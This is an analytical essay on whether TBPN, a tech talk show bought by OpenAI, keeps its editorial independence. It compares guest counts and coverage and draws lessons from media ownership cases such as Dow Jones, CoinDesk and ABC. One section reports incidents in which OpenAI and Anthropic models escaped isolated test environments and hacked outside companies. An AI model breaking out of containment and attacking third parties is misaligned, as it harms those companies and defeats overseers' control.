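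Even a clear change in coverage could have an innocent cause. Coogan might say less about Altman because a trial was under way or because he was tired of the subject. Showing interference would require evidence of what happened off the air, such as a message from Lehane's office or a producer's account of a story the team dropped after a phone call.

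## How the show treats OpenAI's competitors and whether they still appear

Whether OpenAI's competitors still appear on TBPN is some evidence of its editorial independence. They know the hosts and have better information than most viewers, who can't see what happens off the air. They also have something to lose by misjudging the hosts. Google, for example, can stop sending people to the show if it decides that Coogan and Hays now work against it. Its choice wouldn't prove anything by itself, because Google might be too suspicious, or might want publicity enough to come on anyway.

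### The prediction that competitors would leave

In April, Max Tani of Semafor expected the sale to put off at least some guests. Neil Cybart, who writes Above Avalon, noted that publicists across Silicon Valley had seen TBPN as a "safe space", "at least up until yesterday".

On the day of the sale, Coogan told viewers that "the American AI industry is the most important thing," according to TBPN Digest. He said that at Founders Fund he had never treated another investor's win as a loss for his own firm.

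That attitude is easier to keep in venture capital, where several firms can own shares in the same startup, than in selling software. A bank that chooses Codex for its 5,000 programmers is unlikely to also pay for Anthropic's coding tool, and the TBPN team now helps OpenAI win such customers.

A competitor could also believe what Coogan said and still keep its news from him. Suppose a product manager at Google considers briefing the hosts a week before a launch so they can ask informed questions. They would then know the date and main features while spending their afternoons helping OpenAI with its launches. Even if they told nobody, she would be taking a risk for little benefit, so she would probably send them the press release on the morning of the launch. No competitor is known to have done this, but companies rarely announce whom they have stopped briefing.

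The hosts could do without early news more easily than a newspaper could, but they would lose more if people at other AI companies stopped talking to them informally.

### Counting the guests

TBPN's episode notes name the guests, which allows a rough check of the prediction. The comparison below uses one working week from before the sale, December 15 to 19, 2025, and eight weeks from after it, June 1 to 18 and July 13 to August 14, 2026. The week of June 8 to 12 is the closest match for the December week because it is the first of the eight with five broadcasts. The table counts only current staff of five competitors.

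| Company | December 15–19 (5 broadcasts, 23 guests) | June 8–12 (5 broadcasts, 28 guests) | All eight weeks after the sale (36 broadcasts, about 200 guests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 1, probably |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guest in December was Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, who discussed the launch of Gemini 3 Flash, according to TBPN. The later guest who probably works for a competitor is Connor Hayes, who appears in the notes to Coogan and Hays's *TBPN* for June 16. The notes don't name his employer, but he is most likely the Connor Hayes who runs Threads, Meta's competitor to X. If so, he doesn't work on the products that compete with ChatGPT.

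One guest in one week and none in another is too little to draw any conclusion from. The longer period after the sale is more useful, but only if we know how often competitors' staff came on before. If they used to appear in one broadcast out of five, as in that December week, the chance of seeing them in no more than one of 36 broadcasts would be well under 1%. If they used to appear in one out of 20, it would be about 46%. We can't tell from the December week which rate is right, because even at the lower one, about 23% of five-show weeks would include such a guest. StationLM, a site that transcribes and summarizes podcasts with AI, lists six guests for the March 30 show, three days before the sale, and none of them worked for any of the five companies.

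The December week gives no reason to expect many guests from xAI or Microsoft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both appeared on TBPN before the sale, but chief executives of companies that large come on so rarely that a few months without one mean little.

### Launches without guests

Launches are a better test because AI companies most want publicity then. In August 2025, Anthropic's head of developer relations, Alex Albert, came on to discuss the new Claude Opus 4.1, according to TBPN. Kilpatrick's visit in December was also tied to a launch. Neither man was a top executive, so each company only had to spare a product specialist for part of an afternoon.

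After the sale, the hosts covered several launches without a guest from the company involved: Microsoft's Build conference on June 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and 10, and xAI's Grok 4.6 on August 12. Two earlier visits are too few to show how often competitors used to send guests, and Anthropic may have been busy in June. But Fable 5 was a big enough story for the hosts to return to it the next day, and an interview with someone who had worked on it would have suited the show.

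Executives from large companies still appear on TBPN. Guests have included Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon in June and Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, in July. Amazon has invested in OpenAI and AMD sells it chips, so both have reasons to be friendly. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and also runs the software company Sierra, appeared on June 10.

Smaller competitors also still appear on the show. Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the coding company Replit, appeared on July 29, and Russell Kaplan of Cognition, which makes a coding agent, appeared on August 4. Merrill Lutsky appeared in December with the head of Cursor, which makes a coding tool and had just acquired his company, and he returned in June. Replit, Cognition, and Cursor all compete with Codex. They need publicity more than Google does, and they build on models from several AI labs, so they have less reason to treat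 OpenAI as an enemy.

The sponsors changed in a similar way. TBPN's notes for February 5 list 28 of them, including Cognition, Google's Gemini and Graphite, Lutsky's company. By July 31, ten of the 28 appeared again, along with Codex, according to TBPN's *Leopold is Back! Big Tech Earnings, Defense Tech Deep Dive*, but those three did not. They may have stayed away because OpenAI owns the show, or TBPN may not have wanted Codex's competitors alongside Codex. They may also have left for the same reasons as the other 15 missing sponsors, most of which have no conflict with OpenAI.

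Tani and Cybart were probably right about the largest AI companies, though the evidence is weak. Comparing a count of every guest from October 2025 to March 2026 with a count from the six months after the sale would give a much firmer answer.

### Airtime for competitors

TBPN still discusses OpenAI's competitors at length, even when they aren't on the show. Its chapter times show almost 21 minutes on Google DeepMind's reorganization on August 5 and about 25 minutes on Mark Zuckerberg's AI plans on August 10. In July, the hosts spent more than 12 minutes on a proposal by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body to oversee AI.

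Some of the coverage of Google was bleak. According to StationLM, TBPN relayed in August the research firm SemiAnalysis's view that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, meaning one of the companies with the most advanced models. SemiAnalysis's reasons were that many researchers had left and that Google had moved computing power to its cloud business. Hassabis had just stepped back from running DeepMind day to day, so any technology show would have asked what was going wrong there.

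Coverage of hiring is more awkward. On June 18 TBPN ran a six-minute segment called "AI Talent Wars 2.0" and used the title of the short version to announce that Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini project, was joining OpenAI. The hosts still cover such moves like sports transfers, but OpenAI now pays them, and excitement about a big hire helps it recruit the next one.

The show covered Anthropic unevenly. On June 1, when Anthropic was preparing to go public, the chapter on its plans lasted one minute, while the hosts spent almost 32 minutes on YouTubers' box office success. The next day they spent nearly eight minutes on the history of confidential IPO filings, presumably because of Anthropic's news. The hosts spent about two minutes on Fable 5 on June 9 and almost 15 the next day, when they discussed a debate about its safety.

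TBPN put "Anthropic Drama" in the titles of two short versions of the show, in June and August. These titles don't necessarily reflect OpenAI's ownership, since TBPN had titled another short version "Anthropic's Trust Nuke" in February, before the sale. It also uses dramatic titles for other subjects. In August, it ran episodes with titles about the end of mathematics and the end of Hassabis's time as chief executive.

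### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best record of what the hosts thought of Anthropic before the sale is from early March. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's restrictions against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The hosts discussed the order and the dispute at length in a short version of the show, according to StationLM's *Anthropic v. DoW, Paramount wins WB, OpenAI raises $100B* (2026).

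Coogan mostly took the Pentagon's side. He imagined running Ford and selling trucks to the military. He could warn the army that an ordinary pickup had no armour, and charge more for one with bulletproof glass, but he would not expect to decide where the army drove it. He started from the assumption that a company should have "very little say in how the government uses those products". He said the government had to obey the law, and that Congress could pass new laws restricting how the government used technology.

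A truck works roughly as it did on the day Ford sold it, but an AI company keeps updating its model and knows things about the model's failures that the buyer doesn't. The comparison leaves out these differences, which make the dispute hard. Coogan accepted part of this and thought it "totally reasonable" for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say that his models weren't good enough for some military uses. He called that poor salesmanship but responsible.

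His co-host was less patient. He thought the Pentagon needed a reliable supplier because the country was about to go to war, and he was struck that Amodei had not taken an official's call just after the deadline passed. Tyler Cosgrove, the in-house programmer, defended Anthropic on one point. Others had accused the company of objecting to the use of its model in a raid in Venezuela, but Cosgrove pointed out that the reports described only one employee asking another company about it.

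Coogan also corrected a rumour that would have hurt Anthropic. Many people thought being labelled a supply chain risk would stop companies like Nvidia from dealing with Anthropic at all. He explained that the label applied only to those companies' work on government contracts. He added that the disputed contract was worth $200 million, about 2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue.

OpenAI also had an interest in this argument because it had its own agreement with the Pentagon. Coogan mentioned that people were asking why OpenAI had been able to include similar limits when Anthropic had not. He sided with the Pentagon a month before OpenAI bought the show, but neither OpenAI nor TBPN has said when the sale talks began, so they may already have been under way in March. On March 28, five days before the announcement, another short version had "Anthropic Vs. Pentagon" in its title.

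There has been too little coverage since April to compare with this. Searches of TBPN's episode notes and StationLM's transcripts turned up no later discussion of the dispute. A June 15 segment called "The Hand Anthropic Was Dealt" might touch on it, but this is unclear from the title. The most useful evidence would be Coogan's opinion of a case where OpenAI refused something the government wanted. If he still thought the buyer should decide, his view in March was probably based on principle.

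### Two companies whose models broke out

Two similar incidents made public over the summer offered a rare chance to compare how the show treats its owner and a competitor. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Just over a week later, on July 30, Anthropic said systems it was testing had hacked three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) described much the same failure as at OpenAI, with models getting out of a supposedly isolated environment.

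The hosts spent about 25 minutes over two broadcasts on OpenAI's attack, but Anthropic's attack has no chapter of its own in TBPN's notes. On July 31, the day after the disclosure, the show opened with 29 minutes on the near-collapse of a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It then covered big technology companies' earnings before turning to its first guest.

StationLM's summary of that day's short version, *Leopold Stays in the Game, Big Tech Earnings, OpenAI Slashes GPT-5.6 Prices* (2026), doesn't mention Anthropic's attack either. It covers the fund, the earnings, OpenAI's lower prices and an argument about one of OpenAI's benchmark results. StationLM's *TBPN* lists the topics of 20 episodes from July 30 to August 13, including OpenAI's escape but not Anthropic's. The hosts could still have discussed it in passing, for example while reacting to posts on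 X, and only full transcripts would rule that out.

The two disclosures probably did not get equal treatment, and OpenAI came off worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the show protects its owner. Coogan could have used Anthropic's news to help OpenAI by telling viewers that the whole industry had this problem and that Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for being careful, had three victims.

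The difference may have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI's attack came first, and Hugging Face had announced the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible, which gave the story some suspense. Aschenbrenner's fund was a dramatic story about money and famous people, the kind TBPN's audience enjoys. A cynic might also think that OpenAI was happy to let the subject drop. One comparison can't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the simplest fear, that the hosts would play up competitors' scandals and play down OpenAI's.

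A closer comparison of the show's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be possible. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Union could open investigations of both companies as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If it announces both investigations on the same day, the hosts will have to decide how to discuss the two companies in one segment, and neither suspense nor timing could explain a difference in tone.

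### Musk's control of X

TBPN also depends on OpenAI's most hostile competitor to reach its audience. The show streams on X, YouTube and LinkedIn, according to Axios, and at the time of the sale it had more than four times as many followers on X as subscribers on YouTube. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, controls X, and his company SpaceX owns xAI, which makes Grok. Google owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn, and both companies also compete with OpenAI.

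The hosts need X for material as well as viewers. Nearly every broadcast includes segments where they react to posts there, and two such segments on December 18, 2025, totaled more than an hour. They could easily stream on another site, but it would be much harder to find another place where so many founders and investors argue in public all day.

Musk could hurt TBPN without banning it from X if the platform showed its clips to fewer people. The hosts might see their audience shrink and never learn whether he was involved. There is no public sign that this has happened, but the possibility gives Coogan and Hays a reason, unrelated to Lehane, to stay on good terms with Musk.

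TBPN still covers Elon Musk's companies at length. When SpaceX sold shares to the public on June 12, the show cleared its guest schedule for an hour and 45 minutes of coverage, which it called a "gigastream". One 14-minute chapter was titled "Vindication for Elon Musk". A few days later, the show released an interview in which the investor Gavin Baker said SpaceX might be the greatest company of all time.

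This coverage suggests independence, since an owner who wanted to punish a competitor would have disliked it, but there are other possible explanations. Coogan and Hays could also have covered the day this way because they were afraid of losing their audience on X, or because they love rockets and large sums of money, as they did long before OpenAI bought the show.

The hosts have a reason not to offend either side in Musk's lawsuit, but that doesn't make them neutral. They can avoid trouble with both by reporting what the witnesses said and withholding their own opinions, and they did much the same when Altman testified in May.

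## What happened at other outlets bought by companies or people they cover

OpenAI has owned TBPN for only eight months, so it is too early to tell how well it will keep its promise of editorial independence under pressure. Other outlets have spent years under owners they cover, some of whom made much the same promise. The best-documented cases are mostly ones where something went wrong, because an owner who leaves a newsroom alone rarely gets coverage. These cases can show how owners keep or break such promises, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

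### Dow Jones and its special committee

In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corp agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, for $5.6 billion. Some members of the Bancroft family, which had controlled Dow Jones for a century, feared that Murdoch would use the Journal to advance his own interests, according to a Reuters report copied in NBC News Clone's *Wall St. Journal editor's resignation questioned*. They insisted on an agreement to protect the Journal's editors.

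The family had first asked for a separate Dow Jones board, on which five directors from outside News Corp would have the sole right to hire and fire top editors, CJR (Columbia Journalism Review) reported. In the negotiations, this was reduced to a right to approve News Corp's choices.

The final agreement between News Corporation, Dow Jones and a new special committee is public. The committee has five members, who must be independent of News Corp and of both families. Each was initially paid $100,000 a year. News Corp needs the committee's approval to appoint or remove the Journal's managing editor, its editorial page editor and, in most circumstances, the managing editor of Dow Jones Newswires. It also needs approval for changes that could amount to forcing an editor out, such as a large pay cut or a move to another city.

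An editor can take a dispute with News Corp to the committee, whose decision is final. The committee can hire lawyers and investigators at News Corp's expense, ask a court to stop a breach, and publish its findings in the Journal. Anyone who later buys the paper has to accept the same terms. The agreement settles several questions that OpenAI has left open at TBPN, including who judges a breach and what the remedy is. Its main gap is that News Corp sets the size of the editors' budgets, although the editors decide how to spend them.

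The first test came in April 2008, less than five months after the sale closed. Robert Thomson, the Journal's publisher, and Leslie Hinton, the chief executive of Dow Jones, both appointed by News Corp, met the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli. They suggested that it might be better to have their own person running the newspaper, according to the Journal's report, which Talking Biz News quotes. Brauchli resigned about ten days later. He was one of three editors named in the agreement whom News Corp could not remove without the committee's approval.

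The committee learned of Brauchli's resignation from Murdoch, who phoned its members the day before the announcement. It complained that being told afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", but decided there was no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli, according to CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008). Brauchli said he had not thought he needed to report a voluntary resignation.

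The committee said it had no authority to block a resignation. Dean Starkman disagreed in CJR's *The WSJ's Little Committee That Failed* (2008). He argued that major changes to an editor's job needed the committee's approval, and that Thomson's arrival had changed Brauchli's job long before Brauchli left. Starkman thought the committee's duty was to the newspaper and its readers, so it could have acted even though Brauchli did not object.

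Starkman is probably right that the committee could have investigated and made News Corp explain itself in public. But it could hardly have made Brauchli keep editing the paper against his will, and he soon took a job as a consultant to News Corp. The agreement's drafters had planned for an owner who fired an editor or made his job unbearable, but not for one who persuaded him to leave.

In his resignation letter, which Talking Biz News published, Brauchli wrote that the new managers had "scrupulously" avoided imposing political or business views on the coverage. He had reasons to be polite, but the committee had also received no complaints about interference. Although News Corp had replaced an editor, there is no evidence that it had changed any stories.

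The committee then approved Thomson as Brauchli's successor. According to WARC, a marketing news service, it called him an "excellent choice" but called the way he and Hinton had handled Brauchli's departure "unacceptable", and Hinton apologized. Critics had warned about this kind of arrangement before the sale. IBTimes' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* noted that the Dow Jones arrangement resembled one News Corp had set up when it bought the Times of London. Harold Evans, a former editor of the Times, said in the article that the earlier arrangement had not kept Murdoch from influencing the paper's editorial affairs.

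The Journal has since published stories that could have cost Murdoch a lot of money. In 2015 its reporter John Carreyrou was investigating Theranos, a blood-testing company in which Murdoch had reportedly invested $125 million. Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes later testified that she had asked Murdoch to help stop the story, according to O'Brien's *Elizabeth Holmes testifies she reached out to Rupert Murdoch*. The Journal published it a month after she emailed him.

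In 2025, the Journal reported on a letter that Donald Trump had allegedly written to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Trump sued both the paper and Murdoch. Fox News, which Murdoch's family also controls but the committee does not oversee, largely ignored the story, according to Axios' *Trump-Epstein saga splinters the Murdoch empire* (2025). The committee may not explain the difference, because the two outlets have very different audiences, as Axios points out, and Murdoch would have damaged a valuable newspaper if he had suppressed either story.

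According to a 2026 statement from the Dow Jones Special Committee, News Corp still needs the committee's approval to appoint the Journal's editor-in-chief and editorial page editor. Thomas Bray, who chaired the committee during the Brauchli affair, had just stepped down after 18 years. The approval requirement is much better than nothing, since a future owner or executive who wants a compliant editor will have to persuade five outsiders.

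### CoinDesk and the deleted article

CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, had an unusual record of independence while Digital Currency Group, a large investor in crypto companies, owned it. In 2022 CoinDesk published the story that led to the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. The crash that followed hurt Digital Currency Group so badly that it had to sell CoinDesk in 2023. The site had also published unflattering stories about the group, according to CJR's *The Lessons of Crypto Media* (2025).

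Bullish, a crypto exchange that competes with companies CoinDesk covers, bought the site for about $75 million. In its announcement, Bullish (2023) expressed "unwavering support" for CoinDesk's journalistic independence and said the site would remain an independent subsidiary under its existing managers. CoinDesk appointed Matt Murray, a former editor-in-chief of the Wall Street Journal, to chair an editorial committee.

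By February 2024, Bullish had changed CoinDesk's management. One staff member told Fortune (2024) that few people would be upset about the change because the site had been losing revenue, and saw keeping Kevin Reynolds as editor-in-chief as a good sign. Matt Murray remained the only member of the editorial committee, and that June he also became executive editor of the Washington Post.

The article that caused the trouble was an amused account by CoinDesk's Callan Quinn of Justin Sun eating a banana in front of an audience in Hong Kong in November 2024. Sun, the founder of the crypto company Tron, had paid $6.2 million for an artwork consisting of the banana taped to a wall. The article also gave some background on Sun, including fraud charges that US regulators had brought against him and that he was contesting.

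*Billionaire Justin Sun allegedly pushed CoinDesk's new owners to remove banana article* (Schwartz, 2024) reports that Sun's team complained about the tone of the CoinDesk article and that Bullish ordered the editors to take it down. Tron was a major sponsor of Consensus, CoinDesk's conference. The site's journalists asked Bullish to restore the article with an editor's note. Bullish refused, and Murray resigned.

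Four days later, CoinDesk dismissed Reynolds and two deputy editors, one of whom oversaw ethics and standards. Its chief executive, Sara Stratoberdha, told staff that this was a restructuring to cut costs and raise productivity, and repeated that Bullish was committed to independence (Schwartz, 2024, *CoinDesk ownership Bullish fires top editorial staff amid newsroom controversy*). She also said CoinDesk had planned the layoffs and was not making them in response to Quinn's article or the staff's defence of it.

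The staff did not believe this. *Upset CoinDesk staffers send letter to owner* (Roush, 2024) describes a letter they sent to Bullish's chief executive, Tom Farley. They wrote that CoinDesk was no longer an independent subsidiary, that Bullish had "fully absorbed" it, and that the editorial committee had been "all for show". Quinn resigned too.

Stratoberdha's explanation for the layoffs may be partly true, because CoinDesk did have money problems. But a company that wanted to cut costs could have chosen other people, or waited a few months. The deletion is harder to defend. Schwartz noted that the article appeared accurate, and the editors removed it without the usual retraction notice. Sun's team, Farley and Stratoberdha did not respond to Schwartz's questions.

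CoinDesk is more relevant to TBPN than the Journal is, because Bullish is much more like OpenAI. Bullish bought an outlet that covers its own industry, promised independence in a press release and was preparing to sell shares to the public when the dispute broke out. In that dispute, Bullish was protecting a sponsor, and the article wasn't about Bullish itself. OpenAI has many partners, including chip makers, investors and large customers, so a promise that covers only criticism of OpenAI would leave out many of the segments that could cause it trouble. If Coogan made fun of a bank's chief executive in the week the bank was deciding whether to buy Codex for all its programmers, the bank could complain to OpenAI.

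The deletion also did little to help Sun. A copy of the article stayed up on Yahoo News, and many more people heard about it than would have read it on CoinDesk. An owner who removed a clip from TBPN's feeds would also risk drawing more attention to it if somebody noticed it was gone.

### The Washington Post under Jeff Bezos

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post in 2013 with his own money, so Amazon does not own the paper. The Post still has to cover Amazon, his rocket company Blue Origin, and the governments that regulate both or buy from them. *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure* (Folkenflik, 2025) quotes Bezos's written admission that his other interests make him "not an ideal owner" for the paper. CJR has argued that his ownership is a conflict of interest, because nearly every policy the Post covers affects his business, and that the conflict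 is almost entirely unaddressed.

The Post's news reporters still routinely disclose the connection, but three of its editorials did not, according to Kennedy in *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos' conflicts*. Disclosure lets readers judge the reporters' coverage of Amazon for themselves, though it doesn't prove that the coverage is as tough as it would be under another owner.

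Bezos has intervened openly in the Post's opinion pages. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, the Post announced that it would stop endorsing presidential candidates. Bezos said endorsements "create a perception of bias". Craig Berman, a former head of communications at Amazon, told Fortune (2024) that the reason was to protect Blue Origin, which would suffer if the Post endorsed Kamala Harris and Trump won. Berman was guessing at Bezos's motive, but the Post endorsed candidates in some local congressional races that year, which makes the official reason less convincing.

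More than 200,000 subscribers, at least 8% of the total, cancelled within days. Berman predicted that this would not worry Bezos, who is rich enough to absorb the loss. TBPN's audience has even less power over its owner because viewers don't pay. If 8% of them left, the show would lose about 5,600 viewers but no subscription income.

In October 2025, Folkenflik found that the Post's official editorials had addressed at least three subjects in two weeks in which Bezos had a financial interest, without disclosing his interest. Each time, the editorials took positions that favored his finances, according to NPR's findings as quoted by The Daily Beast. One supported Trump's new White House ballroom, to which Amazon had donated. Another backed the military's plans for nuclear reactors, a technology in which Amazon had invested. The third urged Washington to approve self-driving cars just after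 Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, announced it was coming to the city. The Post added a disclosure to the ballroom editorial after a journalism professor pointed out the omission.

Washingtonian (2026) reported in June that the Post had run guest columns, letters and a 50-minute podcast about data centres without mentioning that Bezos founded Amazon, which builds them. The magazine found that the Post disclosed its own partnership with OpenAI even less.

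None of this shows that Bezos ordered any of these editorials. Newspaper owners have traditionally had a say in their editorial pages, and an editor who knows the owner's views may simply have hired people who share them. But the Post's disclosures lapsed most often in its editorials, which is a bad sign for TBPN, where almost everything is opinion. When Coogan and Hays explain why they like advertisements in ChatGPT, they are doing much the same job as the Post's editorial writers when they praise self-driving cars.

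### ABC, NBC and MSNBC

Lehane and his department's newsletter reportedly defended the purchase of TBPN by pointing to television networks with corporate owners. Gold and Stelter recall that RCA created NBC in 1926 partly to sell radios. RCA could profit from any programme that made people want a radio, so it didn't need NBC's announcers to praise RCA. TBPN's hosts, by contrast, discuss OpenAI's products nearly every day.

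MSNBC also differs from TBPN in that Microsoft launched it with NBC, which had its own news operation and reputation to protect. If Microsoft had pushed for kinder coverage of Windows, NBC could have objected. At TBPN, the only comparable partners are the hosts, who now work for OpenAI.

ABC is the least helpful example for OpenAI. In 1998, two years after Disney bought the network, its news programme *20/20* was working on a story about Disney. Peter Schweizer, who had co-written a critical book about the company, suggested the subject. Brian Ross, ABC's best-known investigative reporter, and the producer Rhonda Schwartz pursued it with the approval of Richard Wald, the executive responsible for editorial quality, according to *American Journalism Review*.

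The draft described how child molesters sought jobs at theme parks and singled out Disney as less responsive than other operators. A source at ABC told Time that the report would have said Disney cooperated far less with law enforcement on the problem. David Westin, the president of ABC News, read the drafts and killed the story, reportedly after shouting matches with Ross and Schwartz.

ABC denied that Disney, its parent company, was the reason. Its spokeswoman said the draft "did not work" and that Westin had decided without influence from Disney's executives, according to E! Online. Schweizer asked whether ABC would have had this problem with a story about any other company. Brill's Content (1998), a magazine about the news media, investigated and concluded that ABC had probably killed the story because it feared offending Disney.

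Both accounts could be right. Westin may have received no instructions and honestly found the draft weak, and still have held a story about his employer to a standard he would not have applied to one about a hotel chain. Editors often reject drafts, so outsiders could show that he had treated this one differently only if he had approved a similar draft about another company. Self-censorship is hard to prove even in a case like this, where an experienced reporter had finished a draft and people in the newsroom were willing to talk to the press.

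ABC also had an internal safeguard in Wald, who had let the story go ahead, but Westin could overrule him. Anyone at TBPN assigned to protect its independence would be in the same position if Lehane, or a later supervisor of the show, had the last word.

### Companies that own newsletters in their own field

The purchase of TBPN also follows a newer practice of companies buying small outlets whose audiences might become their customers. Robinhood, a share-trading app, bought the financial newsletter MarketSnacks in 2019 and renamed it Robinhood Snacks. In 2023 it launched a larger media business, Sherwood, as Axios noted in its report on the TBPN sale.

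Readers could see who owned Robinhood Snacks from its new name, so there was less need for separate disclosure. Newcomers to TBPN can't tell from its name that OpenAI owns it.

The conflict of interest at Robinhood Snacks was also different. Most of its items were about other companies, such as a retailer's earnings or a new streaming service, and Robinhood had little reason to care whether they were favourable. It earned money when people traded, so its main interest was in making markets seem exciting and easy to understand. The newsletter could report a retailer's profits accurately and still encourage readers to trade more than was good for them. TBPN could similarly influence its viewers by making AI in general seem exciting, without saying anything unfair about Google.

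In January 2021, the newsletter's owner, Robinhood, infuriated many of its customers by stopping them from buying shares in GameStop and several other companies. The newsletter's issues from that week would be a much better test of its independence than its ordinary coverage of retailers, because they would show how it handled news about its owner.

HubSpot, which sells marketing software, has bought several outlets, including the business newsletter The Hustle. In *OpenAI's TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* (2026), HubSpot's head of media, Jonathan Hunt, says that the outlets operate with editorial independence and that audiences don't care who "signs the checks" as long as they trust the people making the content. He also explains that HubSpot makes money from the outlets by turning their readers into sales leads instead of selling advertisements. Hunt has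 an obvious interest in defending this model, but it probably works for general business advice, because a reader who wants to know how someone started a bakery has little reason to worry that HubSpot sells software.

Hunt is less sure that OpenAI can do the same. TBPN's audience is small, and the usual way to profit from such an audience is through branded content and advertising. He warns that using the show this way would make its independence hard to sustain. TBPN already runs advertisements for Codex.

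Penn Entertainment, which runs casinos, bought the sports and comedy outlet Barstool Sports and later sold it back to its founder, Dave Portnoy, according to Axios. If OpenAI no longer wants to own TBPN, selling it to Coogan and Hays would do more for the show's independence than any clause in the current contract is likely to.

### The safeguards compared

The table compares TBPN's known safeguards with those of the other outlets. An outlet marked "None known" may still have internal rules that its owner never published.

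| Outlet | Outside body | Veto over dismissals | Published text | Separate budget | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Yes, five members | Yes, for top editors | Yes, the full agreement | No, News Corp sets it | None in the agreement, but coverage of the owner must be fair |
| CoinDesk | One person, who resigned in 2024 | None known | Press release only | None known | None known |
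| Washington Post | None known | None known | None known | None known | Routine for reporters, often missing in opinion |
| ABC News in 1998 | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Robinhood Snacks | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known, but the owner's name was in the title |
| TBPN | None announced | Unknown | Announcement only | No guaranteed sum announced | None announced |

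TBPN's publicly known editorial protections look most like CoinDesk's, but are weaker in one respect, because Bullish named an outsider to oversee CoinDesk's newsroom. The terms of TBPN's secret contract could bring its protections closer to the Journal's. OpenAI could settle which comparison fits by publishing the clause, as Dow Jones and News Corp did with theirs, and a fair agreement about editorial decisions should contain nothing embarrassing to reveal.

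The safeguards don't fully explain what happened. CoinDesk published a story that helped ruin its owner's business when it belonged to Digital Currency Group. It had an editorial committee under Bullish, but an article about a banana was still taken down. The owner's character and finances probably mattered more than the committee. The Journal published its reporting on Theranos and Trump 8 and 18 years after its sale, so there is at least one exception to The Slop's claim that conflicts between newsrooms and corporate parents usually end in the parent's favour over time.

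### Where the comparison with TBPN fails

Coogan and Hays are much harder to replace than a newspaper editor. Most readers of the Journal could not have named Brauchli, and the paper came out as usual after he left. A veto over dismissals would therefore add less protection at TBPN than it does at the Journal, except for the producers.

But the hosts could still leave by agreement, as Brauchli did. If OpenAI offered them a comfortable role elsewhere in the company and they accepted, a veto over dismissals would not apply. An agreement for TBPN would need to cover what happens to the show if they leave, for example by giving an outside body a say in choosing the next hosts.

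TBPN is also a commentary show, and interference with commentary leaves fewer traces. Outsiders could ask about ABC's draft, the page CoinDesk deleted, which had a copy on Yahoo, and the email Holmes sent Murdoch, which prosecutors later showed in court. If TBPN's producer drops a story from the morning's list, there is no draft and no reporter who spent months on it. CoinDesk's journalists could also write a joint letter without any one of them being singled out, which would be difficult on a staff of 11. So the absence of a scandal at TBPN is weaker evidence of independence than it would be at a newspaper.

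The biggest difference is that OpenAI also wants the TBPN team to do marketing. Nobody in these accounts asked Ross to write advertisements for Disney's theme parks or Carreyrou to help Theranos find customers. Under the Dow Jones agreement, the managing editor, not News Corp, decides whether advertisers or other businesses may use the Journal's staff.

OpenAI could afford to copy the arrangement. At the original rate, five committee members would cost $500,000 a year, or 0.25% of a $200 million purchase price, and a show with 11 employees would probably need only one arbitrator. The rule about staff would let Coogan turn down a Codex campaign if it came too close to something he planned to review. But a committee can't protect him from work he is glad to do, and he has said he expects the marketing work to justify the deal, so he might never want to use the rule.

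## What studies of media ownership have measured

Economists and political scientists have studied how often owners change coverage by counting stories, ratings and guests at many outlets, including ones where nothing went wrong. Nobody seems to have done this for TBPN yet.

### Film reviews by a studio's sister companies

A film critic whose employer also owns a studio is in much the same position as Coogan when he discusses Codex. *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) compared how outlets owned by News Corp and Time Warner rated films from their own company's studios with how they rated other films. News Corp owned 20th Century Fox and the Wall Street Journal, and Time Warner owned Warner Bros. and Time magazine.

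News Corp's critics gave Fox's films higher ratings than other studios' films, but they may have liked the kind of film Fox makes. To allow for this, DellaVigna and Hermle used individual users' ratings on online film sites to match each film with others that appealed to people with the same tastes. After the matching, they found no bias at either company. They could rule out an average effect as small as about 0.08 stars out of four, or one extra star in every thirteen reviews. They also found no sign that outlets were more likely to review their own studio's films when the films were good.

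Whether a study finds bias depends heavily on the comparison it uses. Good Authority, a political science site, reported on an early draft by DellaVigna and a different co-author, Alec Kennedy, which concluded that reviewers were "mildly biased". A study of TBPN could go wrong in the same way. Coogan and Hays liked OpenAI's plan for advertisements in ChatGPT before they worked for the company, so counting their favorable comments about OpenAI today would confuse bias with their own preferences.

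The film study's main weakness for judging TBPN is that the critics' employers had little to gain from a slightly kinder review, which would sell only a few more tickets to one film.

### A law worth billions to the owners

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened the limits on owning television stations, and some newspapers belonged to companies that stood to profit. In *Corporate ownership and news bias*, Gilens and Hertzman (2000) compared those newspapers' coverage of the change with that of newspapers whose owners had nothing to gain. They found "substantial differences" that depended on the owners' financial interests.

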